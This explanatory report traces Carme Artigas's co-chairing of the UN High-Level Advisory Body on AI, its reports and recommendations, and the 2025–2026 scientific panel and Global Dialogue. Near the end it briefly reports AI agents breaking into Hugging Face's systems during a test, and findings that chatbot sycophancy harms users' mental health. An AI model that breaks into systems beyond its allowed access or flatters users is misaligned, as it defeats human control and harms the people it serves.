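# Carme Artigas and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

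## The Advisory Body and its interim report, October to December 2023

Carme Artigas, a Spanish technology entrepreneur and former government official, co-chaired the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence with James Manyika of Google. UN Secretary-General António Guterres brought together the body's 39 experts in October 2023 to propose how the world might govern AI. In its interim report of December 2023, the body argued that AI needs global governance and listed the functions such governance would have to perform. It made seven recommendations in its final report of September 2024. Only the UN's member states could put any of these proposals into effect.

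Artigas trained as a chemical engineer and co-founded Synergic Partners, a big-data company, in 2006. Telefónica bought it at the end of 2015, and she stayed on as chief executive until late 2018, according to Euroamerica's *Carme Artigas* (2021). In January 2020 she became Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, a new post just below minister, as the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation* (2020) announced. Her department managed almost 30% of the EU recovery funds that reached Spain, according to the Ministerio de Educación, FP y Deportes' *Carme Artigas* (2023), and launched a national AI strategy. In the second half of 2023 Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate European law. That made Artigas the Spanish chief negotiator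 on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023) described her. The negotiators reached a deal in December, and on 19 December she announced that she was leaving government. The decree in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023) ended her post eight days later. Artigas was therefore still a government official when the interim report came out on 21 December, but worked on the final report as an independent.

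### Mandate and members

Guterres had first proposed an advisory body on AI in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of 2020, well before chatbots made the subject urgent. The terms of reference, annexed to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), called for a high-level analysis of options by the end of 2023 and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report could cover the functions, form and timetable of "a new international agency" for AI. El Cronista reported that Artigas, as Secretary of State, had backed an international AI agency based in Spain. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported the work, funded by donors rather than the regular UN budget.

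Guterres chose the members from government nominations and an open call. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides report more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the UN's page about the body gives over 2,000 nominations. The 39 members came from 33 countries. Some documents list 38 because the terms of reference counted the member secretary, technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, separately. The other members included a minister from the United Arab Emirates, officials from Germany, Kenya and Singapore, professors from Beijing, the head of an AI centre at a Moscow university and a Franciscan friar who lectures in Rome.

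All of the members served in a personal capacity. UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024) records a press conference in August 2024 at which a Reuters journalist asked whether the proposals would bind anyone. Artigas said they would not. The members advise the Secretary-General, who decides whether to make a formal proposal to the member states, and those states then decide for themselves. She added that she did not represent Spain. Serving in a personal capacity let the members write in weeks what governments might have taken years to negotiate, but no government had agreed to the text. Their most immediate chance to influence policy was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states were preparing for September 2024. Guterres, whose launch remarks appear in the UN's *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary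 Progress for Humanity*, wanted the recommendations to contribute to those negotiations.

### How the members worked

The Advisory Body first met online on 27 October 2023 and published its interim report eight weeks later. Its members divided into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. They met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, during the last round of AI Act talks. Those talks had begun on the afternoon of 6 December and, according to Agence Europe, ran for 22 hours before the first break.

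Artigas described the co-chair's job as that of a "referee". She told the journalists in Geneva that it had not been easy, but that the trade-offs between members had brought out the best of both sides. In *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*, a UN News interview from her last day in government, she had called reaching agreement "definitely a challenge". She said it helped that other initiatives, such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the British AI Safety Summit, had already taken place, and that the members shared some aims: to spread the benefits of AI, to prevent a divide between countries that have it and countries that do not, and to protect human rights without hampering innovation. Few people would oppose these aims, and Artigas did not say which questions had divided the members or how the co-chairs settled them.

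The interim report carries a disclaimer that it represents a "majority consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

### The dispute over company influence

Technology companies employed five of the body's 39 members. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Manyika as a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet, Mira Murati as chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton as chief responsible AI officer of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano as chief technology officer of Sony, and Nazneen Rajani as lead researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. At the Geneva press conference, a journalist from The UN Brief asked whether technology companies were shaping the work "a little too much".

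Artigas disagreed. She pointed to the many members from academia and non-governmental organisations and said she was happy with the group's diversity. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member who lectures at a digital university in Senegal, replied that including everyone has to mean including the companies, and he saw no problem with having them in the group.

Artigas has a point about headcount. Five of the 39 members is about one in eight, and academics far outnumbered them. But the journalist had asked about influence, which can't be judged from headcount alone. One of the two co-chairs was a Google executive, which matters if co-chairs act as referees, and neither reply dealt with that.

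The interim report offers mixed evidence on whether companies had captured the committee. The members complained that the rewards of AI go to a few companies in even fewer states, and they rejected reliance on self-regulation, which one would not expect from a captured committee. But David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, found it puzzling that a report centred on concentrated power never raised competition law. Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, also asked what harmonised rules would achieve "apart from predictability for multinational corporations". He did not blame the company members for either problem, and haste would explain the omission of competition law just as well. The company employees did not all think alike, either. Nazneen Rajani (2024), in *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations*, warned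 that start-ups and developing nations were at a clear disadvantage, though by then she ran a start-up herself, Collinear AI.

### The global governance deficit and the risks of AI

The interim report starts from what the Advisory Body's members called a global governance deficit. The members compared nine AI governance initiatives from 2023, including the EU's AI Act, China's interim measures on AI services and a US executive order. They found similar terms in all nine, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, but no agreement on how to put these principles into practice. Many countries, especially in the Global South, had taken no part in the discussions. In many places, the members wrote, governance amounted to "self-policing" by the companies that build and use AI.

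They thought a complete list of AI's risks would be "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. Instead they asked who or what stands to be harmed, and arrived at six headings:

- Individuals, who may lose their safety to autonomous weapons, a fair trial to software that predicts reoffending, or their privacy to biometric recognition.
- Groups, which may face discrimination or isolation. The members named children, the elderly and people with disabilities.
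- Society, where the worries include elections, disinformation, the rule of law and trust in the news.
- The economy, with concentrated power and dependence on other people's technology.
- Systems such as finance, critical infrastructure and the natural environment.
- Values and norms, for which the members gave no examples.

The same technology can appear under more than one heading. Autonomous weapons are listed under the first as a threat to a person's life and under the third as a threat to international security. The scheme also includes harms that don't come from a fault in any particular system, such as concentrated power. But it does not indicate how likely or severe each harm is, and it has no entry for humans losing control of AI, a danger to everyone at once that is hard to place in a scheme that sorts people by how exposed they are. Elsewhere, the members noted the concern that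 uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence and the disagreement over how to assess it, and they wrote that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out.

The members called this a first attempt, to be developed into a framework for assessing risk. They drew one red line, that machines should not target and harm human beings on their own. They also warned of "missed uses" of AI. Hundreds of millions of students lack good schooling, they argued, and keeping AI out of education for the sake of caution may leave them worse off. Kaye welcomed the attention to present harms in a debate full of science fiction, but wanted the final report to pair specific harms with specific remedies.

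### Five guiding principles

The members set out five principles for any new institution:

1. Governance should include everyone and benefit everyone. All countries, big or small, must be able to take part, and people in poorer countries should be able to build AI as well as use it.
2. It must serve the public interest. Avoiding harm is not enough, and member states need to enforce binding rules on companies.
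3. It should develop together with the governance of data, including "data commons", shared public datasets for problems such as climate change and public health.
4. It must be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society working alongside governments. Existing institutions keep their roles, and a new structure takes on coordination and supervision.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

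The principles are very general. Kaye observed that the data principle endorses both protecting personal data and using it, with no rule for cases where the two conflict. He also asked whether "universal buy-in" in the fourth principle meant all states or only most of them. His sharpest complaint was that the members wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law but never mentioned the UN's own human rights office.

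On the day the interim report was published, four members of the body's Executive Committee presented its principles in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, an article distributed to newspapers by Project Syndicate. The four were Artigas, Manyika, Ian Bremmer of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. The article's five principles differ slightly from the report's. The article begins with the need to tailor solutions to different local risks, whereas the report begins with inclusion. The article's data principle covers privacy and personal agency but omits the report's data commons. Harmonising regulation, which is part of the report's fourth principle, is a separate principle in the article. The article still mentions the exclusion of the Global South, but as part of the case for a UN role. The four called their proposals "a floor, not a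 ceiling", so the differences may only reflect loose summary. Still, only four members signed the article, whereas the wider group agreed to the report.

### Seven functions, from assessment to binding norms

The functions are the most concrete part of the interim report. The members arranged them by institutional "hardness" and estimated how long the tasks under each function would take to set up. They did not define "hardness", but Kaye took it to mean a scale from soft law to hard law.

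| Function | What it would involve | Models the members cited | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Expert reports, perhaps every six months; scanning for cross-border risks; rating AI models by risk | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make national rules work together | A global framework that states endorse at the UN | UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union | 6–24 months |
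| 3. Harmonise standards and safety | Common standards; measures of AI's environmental impact | A network of national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | Standards for labelling and exchanging data; rules on liability; training for public servants | Financial Action Task Force; the SWIFT payments network | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Joint research; common datasets; open models | CERN in particle physics; ITER in nuclear fusion | 12–24 months |
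| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Incident reports; an emergency capacity that includes "off-switches" | International Atomic Energy Agency; World Health Organization | 36 months |
| 7. Hold actors to agreed norms | Negotiated norms, some perhaps binding; verification | World Trade Organization; the UN's reviews of human rights | 24–36 months |

The order is easier to understand from the time estimates than from the word "hardness." An expert panel can start writing within a year if it has funding. Verification requires governments to let outsiders check on them and their companies, and few governments volunteer for that.

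The members were more careful about binding rules than the UN's press release, which listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions (UN, 2023). In the report, they wrote only that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also play an important role. They did firmly demand binding rules in the second principle, but addressed that demand to member states. They added that the UN should not try to be the sole arbiter of AI governance.

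The members said that some new structure was necessary but put off describing it until the final report. The functions could go to individual institutions or to a network of them, and the members declined to propose a single model yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw this as part of a wider change of mood, in which many people had come to expect several overlapping institutions less than a year after calls for one global AI agency. The members invited comments from anyone until 31 March 2024.

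## The final report and its seven recommendations, 2024

The members invited comments on the interim report and received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. In the spring of 2024 they also held 18 "deep dives", sessions with outside experts on subjects such as children, agriculture, religion and military AI, with more than 500 participants. The members met in person twice more, in Geneva and in Singapore. They held more than 40 further consultations with governments, UN agencies and others, from Davos to Moscow to Silicon Valley, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report. The launch announcement, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), gives the number as more than 50.

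Governments, companies, academics and civil society gave their strongest support to the principle that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. They disagreed about institutions, with some civil society and international organisations asking for a new body with "muscle and teeth". US officials, whose feedback appears with the text of the UN's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, thought it premature to call for any new UN mechanism before there was agreement on what existing agencies could not do. The officials also asked the body's members to present their recommendations as expert analysis rather than as proposals for upcoming UN negotiations. This request conflicted with Guterres's hopes for the Global Digital Compact.

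### The 118-country count

The members still saw a global governance deficit, and they measured it by counting which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the UN's Western group.

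The figure for countries that joined everything means little, because only G7 members could have joined the G7 statement, and the seven countries are the G7. The figure of 118 is more robust, because dropping the G7 statement would not change it. But it does not distinguish countries that the organisers left out from countries that never tried to join, and the OECD principles, for one, are open to newcomers. The advisory body's members also left out the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The count therefore shows that most of the world has no part in AI diplomacy outside the UN, a finding that is convenient for a UN body but hard to dispute.

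Wider membership would not fix the whole deficit. The members also found that initiatives did not coordinate with each other, even within the UN. The members listed 29 documents from different UN agencies specifically about AI, none of them binding. Few commitments came with money or follow-up.

### The Risk Global Pulse Check

The office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed experts for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024 to find out which harms they expected from AI. It received 348 responses from 68 countries. The office invited people mainly through its own networks and those of the body's members, including participants in the deep dives, and added others along the way to improve the regional balance. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

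Damage to the integrity of information ranked highest, with 78% of respondents concerned or very concerned. The next highest were states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%), inequality from concentrated wealth and power (74%), and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors (72%). Only two harms concerned fewer than half of respondents: unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, including loss of human control (42%), and unintended interactions among several AI systems (38%).

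The survey cannot show what share of the world's AI experts hold a view, because its respondents were not a random sample. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, and a fifth were American. Some also took part in the deep dives, so the two are not independent. The survey is more useful for comparing answers within the sample. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned than those within it about most of the harms, including unintended autonomous action, which they rated 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 in the Western group. The data support the members' argument that such differences are a reason to include every region when drawing up a list of risks.

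The low ranking of autonomous action needs careful reading because the question was about change within 18 months. An expert who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The ranking is also out of date. The 42% is a forecast from May 2024, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were still mostly a prospect and respondents had seen little of them. Among the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. The 18 months ended in November 2025, and agents have since come into wide use.

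### The proposed panel

The members' first recommendation was an independent scientific panel on AI, with 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines. The experts would be unpaid and serve in a personal capacity. Member states could nominate them or they could put themselves forward, much as with the Advisory Body itself. The panel would run for three to five years at first, meet in person perhaps twice a year and publish three kinds of work:

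- an annual report on what AI can do, its opportunities and risks, and where scientists agree or need more research;
- a quarterly digest on uses of AI that could help with the Sustainable Development Goals;
- special reports when new risks or gaps in governance appear.

The main precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gathers existing research so that governments can negotiate from a common account of the science. The proposed panel would do the same for AI and would not necessarily do its own research. The members thought that a shared understanding of a problem has to come before a shared policy, and they credited the climate panel with steering UN climate negotiations towards concrete results. But they warned against copying it directly. AI changes faster than the climate, which is presumably why they added the special reports. The main report, however, would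 come once a year rather than every six months, as the interim report had suggested.

The members wanted the panel to narrow the knowledge gap between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else, yet they gave it no right to obtain anything from those companies. The interim report had at least called for arrangements with companies on access to information. Without such access, the panel could still sort through published research, which would help governments with few experts of their own, but it would know only what the companies chose to tell it about unreleased models.

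### The proposed dialogue

The advisory body proposed a policy dialogue twice a year so that governments could discuss the panel's findings. It would take place alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and the Global South. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each meeting, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. The advisory body compared the relationship between the panel and the dialogue to that between the climate panel and the annual UN climate conference.

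Participants in the dialogue would exchange good practice, look for ways to make national rules compatible and discuss the panel's reports, but they would not negotiate rules. The members called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests diverge so much. They hoped that regular contact between countries that distrust each other would build habits and lines of communication for use in a crisis.

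Governments could also use the dialogue to voluntarily report serious AI incidents, meaning those that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. A government that has lost control of an incident has good reasons to keep quiet, and in many cases a company would know the details first. The members pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization, where states share information about nuclear safety and disease outbreaks. Unlike the dialogue, which would be a meeting, those are established agencies with staff to receive the reports.

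### Standards, capacity, money, data and an office

The remaining five recommendations are more practical. One is an **AI standards exchange**, which would bring the main international standards bodies together with companies and civil society to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. Those bodies had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency still had no agreed definition. The members did not want the UN to write more standards.

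The **capacity development network** would link training and research centres around the world, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials and lend computing power and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs. The members noted that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters is in a developing country, though they admitted that this is a rough measure, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. In a second survey, in August 2024, the envoy's office asked about 120 experts when AI was likely to bring major progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Of these experts, 46% expected it within three years for richer countries and 21% for poorer ones. The survey closed four weeks before the report came out, probably too late to shape the recommendations much.

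A **global fund for AI** would pay for shared computing, datasets and testing tools in countries that could not afford them. The members estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, but large compared with similar UN funds. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports development projects of all kinds, raised $57.7 million in 2023, and companies had given it only $83,155 in total since 2017. The members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", but were careful not to promise poor countries the most advanced computing, which even rich ones struggle to buy.

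The **global AI data framework** would set out common definitions and principles for training data, standards for recording where data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it. One mechanism is the data trust, in which people pool their data and trustees control access on terms the owners set. The framework need not be binding. The members suggested that the UN's trade law commission, which already drafts model laws, begin the work.

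Finally, a small **AI office** in the UN Secretariat would support all of this work and advise the Secretary-General. Other UN agencies would lend it some of its staff. The members thought one office would cost less than separate support for each new body.

### From functions to recommendations

The seven recommendations do not match the interim report's seven functions one to one.

| Function in the interim report | What the members recommended | What they left out or put off |
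|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Scientific panel | Rating AI models by risk |
| 2. Make national rules work together | Policy dialogue | A global framework for states to endorse |
| 3. Harmonise standards and safety | Standards exchange | Specific measures of environmental impact |
| 4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | Capacity network; data framework | Rules on liability |
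| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Capacity network; global fund; data framework | Little of substance |
| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Voluntary sharing of incidents in the dialogue | Emergency capacity and "off-switches" |
| 7. Hold actors to agreed norms | Nothing directly | Negotiated norms, verification and enforcement |

The members mostly kept the tasks that they had expected to take up to 24 months and postponed those that they had expected to take longer. The AI office had no function of its own in the interim report, but the fourth guiding principle had called for a new structure to coordinate and supervise. The office would coordinate but not supervise.

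The advisory body made an exception to this caution for weapons. In a passage outside the seven recommendations, it urged member states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked. The body counted 120 member states that already supported one.

### The decision against an agency

The members declined to propose the international AI agency that their terms of reference had allowed for and that Artigas had once backed. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. That lack of appetite is easy to believe after the American feedback, but it does not show that an agency would be a bad idea. On the merits, the members reported feedback that states would first have to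 take on treaty obligations. No such obligations existed for AI, so inspectors would have had no rules to check compliance against.

They also doubted the most popular model, the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they will not build nuclear weapons. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and processes that states largely control, but the members pointed out that companies hold much of the most powerful AI. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. Civil aviation was no better a model, because regulators can tell an airliner from a fighter jet, whereas general-purpose AI has both civilian and military uses.

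Many prominent people had wanted an agency, though not all of them wanted the same one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) lists Guterres, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak among those who had called for some kind of international body. The paper itself proposes giving one institution a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI and banning such work everywhere else, which goes far beyond anything the Advisory Body considered.

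*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more modest case. It concedes that nobody had worked out the idea of an IAEA for AI in detail when it became popular in mid-2023. Critics objected that states disagreed about the risks, that software is intangible and that the IAEA had itself failed. The paper replies that an agency can start small. The IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They now involve intrusive inspections, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to the agency. This is a good answer to the worry about expense but a weaker one to the disagreement over risk, because no AI event has united governments in alarm as Hiroshima did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists that disagreement among the common objections.

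The members' objection about hiding is also less decisive than it looks. In a footnote, they observed that the most advanced AI systems, arguably the most important to control, were becoming more expensive even as any given system became cheaper. An agency that watched only the most expensive systems would have a task more like the IAEA's than the members suggested.

They did not rule an agency out for good. They named three developments that might justify one:

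- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The proposed panel could commission research on when to act, and member states would decide. But the advisory body's members attached no tests to the three thresholds, so governments could argue for years over whether AI had reached one. The members admitted that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. If states began building the agency only once they agreed about the danger, the 36 months that the members had allowed for setting up verification and enforcement would add to the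 delay.

### Too little, or in the wrong place

Guterres welcomed the recommendations as "a blueprint to build on existing efforts", in a launch message reported by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had supported the members' work and submitted research to them, criticised this approach in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). The group called the result closer to a "plug-in" than to the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. It complained that the members were now filling gaps in a patchwork instead of starting from the functions that the world needed, and that the new bodies might prove irrelevant in a field already crowded with initiatives.

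The comparison of functions and recommendations supports much of this complaint. The group was especially unhappy that aligning national rules with human rights standards had lost priority to general cooperation. It also thought the UN should be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it helped anyone gain access to AI. That order makes sense if the main danger is careless use. But for a government outside the G7 with no computing power, access may be the reason to take part. The members also hoped that the fund would give countries with different rules an incentive to work out common ones.

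Global Partners Digital also worried that a single AI office close to the Secretary-General, which it expected to be in New York, might be harder for campaigners to reach. Digital policy at the UN has long been spread over many agencies and forums, which gives campaigners several ways to influence it. The members had planned for the office to consult civil society and for existing forums to continue, so the danger would come more from how the UN ran the office than from its design.

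In the final report, the members addressed some of David Kaye's objections to the interim report more fully than others. They included the UN's human rights office, whose absence Kaye had noted, as a source of staff for the AI office and a participant in the work on standards. They listed competition law as a possible subject for workshops but left its enforcement to national and regional authorities. The data framework, they wrote, would not prescribe how existing data rights apply internationally, which leaves the conflict between protecting personal data and using it to national law.

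## What governments adopted from the report, 2024 to 2026

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The compact committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the design of both for later. They also asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity-building, meaning the skills, data and computing power that poorer countries lack, and to propose a UN office to coordinate work on digital technology. According to slides by the UN AI Advisory Body, they only encouraged standards organisations to work together and countries to cooperate on high-quality datasets.

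Three days is too short to add a new idea to an agreement among 193 governments, so the final report cannot have been the origin of the panel or the dialogue. Any influence must have come earlier, through the interim report, which had proposed regular expert assessments, or through the members' consultations with governments during the Compact's negotiation. The clearest trace of influence is in the Compact's paragraph on financing, under which the Secretary-General is to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. The paragraph on the panel and the dialogue does not mention the body. The United Nations Information Center, Washington D.C., credits the Advisory Body with the finding that international talks needed a scientific basis, and presents the panel as the answer. The UN has an interest in giving that account, but the panel's resemblance to what the interim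 report proposed supports it.

### Resolution 79/325

Member states took another eleven months to agree on the details, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the negotiations. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote. Its text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), cites the Compact as its basis and never mentions the Advisory Body.

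The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and continue to do so if appointed. The experts elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Their main task is an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.

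The Scientific Panel is close in size and term to the one the Advisory Body proposed. Its thematic briefs can serve the same purpose as the special reports the Advisory Body wanted, but member states dropped the quarterly digest on the Sustainable Development Goals. They also kept more control over appointments to the panel than they had over the Advisory Body, whose members Guterres chose himself. Like the proposed panel, the Scientific Panel has no right to information from AI companies.

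Member states cut the dialogue back further. The Global Dialogue meets once a year rather than twice, for up to two days, and alternates between Geneva and New York, with no meetings in the Global South. Its subjects include safe AI systems, human rights and open-source software, but not the voluntary reporting of serious incidents. The co-chairs of each meeting write a summary, and those of the second meeting must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

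Both bodies must keep to civilian AI. This excludes states' use of AI in armed conflict, one of the main worries in the Risk Global Pulse Check. The limit was already in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a negotiating draft from July. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and allows donors to contribute if they do so publicly.

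### The vote on the panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the experts on Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

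The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a broader case that month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people. In his view, policy that dwells on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered those countries American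 AI instead, with technical volunteers to help install it and loans from US agencies.

Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported in June that the American government also feared Russia and China would shape any global standards. However, a State Department official was open to coordinating on harms that had already appeared.

The resolution does not allow the panel to prescribe policy or the dialogue to make rules, so the charge that the UN was trying to "regulate or stifle" AI does not fit it. The United States had not asked for a vote when the General Assembly created both bodies, though it was willing to vote alone. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation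 with the Commonwealth of Independent States. Still, a government that opposes all global rules has some reason to object early, because the "common understandings" due after the second dialogue could become a starting point for such rules.

The supporters had different priorities. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran also wanted developing countries to be heard. The European Union, joined by Canada, Australia, South Korea and others, stressed scientific independence. The United Kingdom urged the experts to publish their procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements.

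China has meanwhile been building its own institution. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organisation and expects to host it, so American fears of Chinese influence apply better to it than to the UN panel, where no country may hold more than two of the 40 seats.

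### The panel's first reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. The panel had about three months to write a report for the first Global Dialogue. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, and a full report is due in 2027.

The experts' main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. They also said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Tanner and colleagues highlight the findings that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control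 lag behind. The experts also documented links between severe harm to mental health and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Tony Oweke had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argued that governments need assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Five researchers, including former Advisory Body member Virginia Dignum, argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

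The panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, but it devoted its first brief, on 21 September, to a break-in by AI agents. Between May and July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI had started. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) that in that summer "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

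The Advisory Body had hoped for this kind of quick response to a new risk. The brief also concerned a danger that experts in the Risk Global Pulse Check had ranked second from last in 2024. But its call for better safeguards comes close to a policy recommendation, and the distinction the co-chairs drew in July may be hard to maintain. Another brief, on capacity-building, followed on 22 November. It highlighted the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, since many models perform worse, and can be less safe, outside the major languages.

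### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, as Global Partners Digital had in its criticism of the final report. The Advisory Body's members had evidently anticipated governments' preference for capacity-building.

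Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting on 6 and 7 July. Most UN members attended, though counts differ. The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

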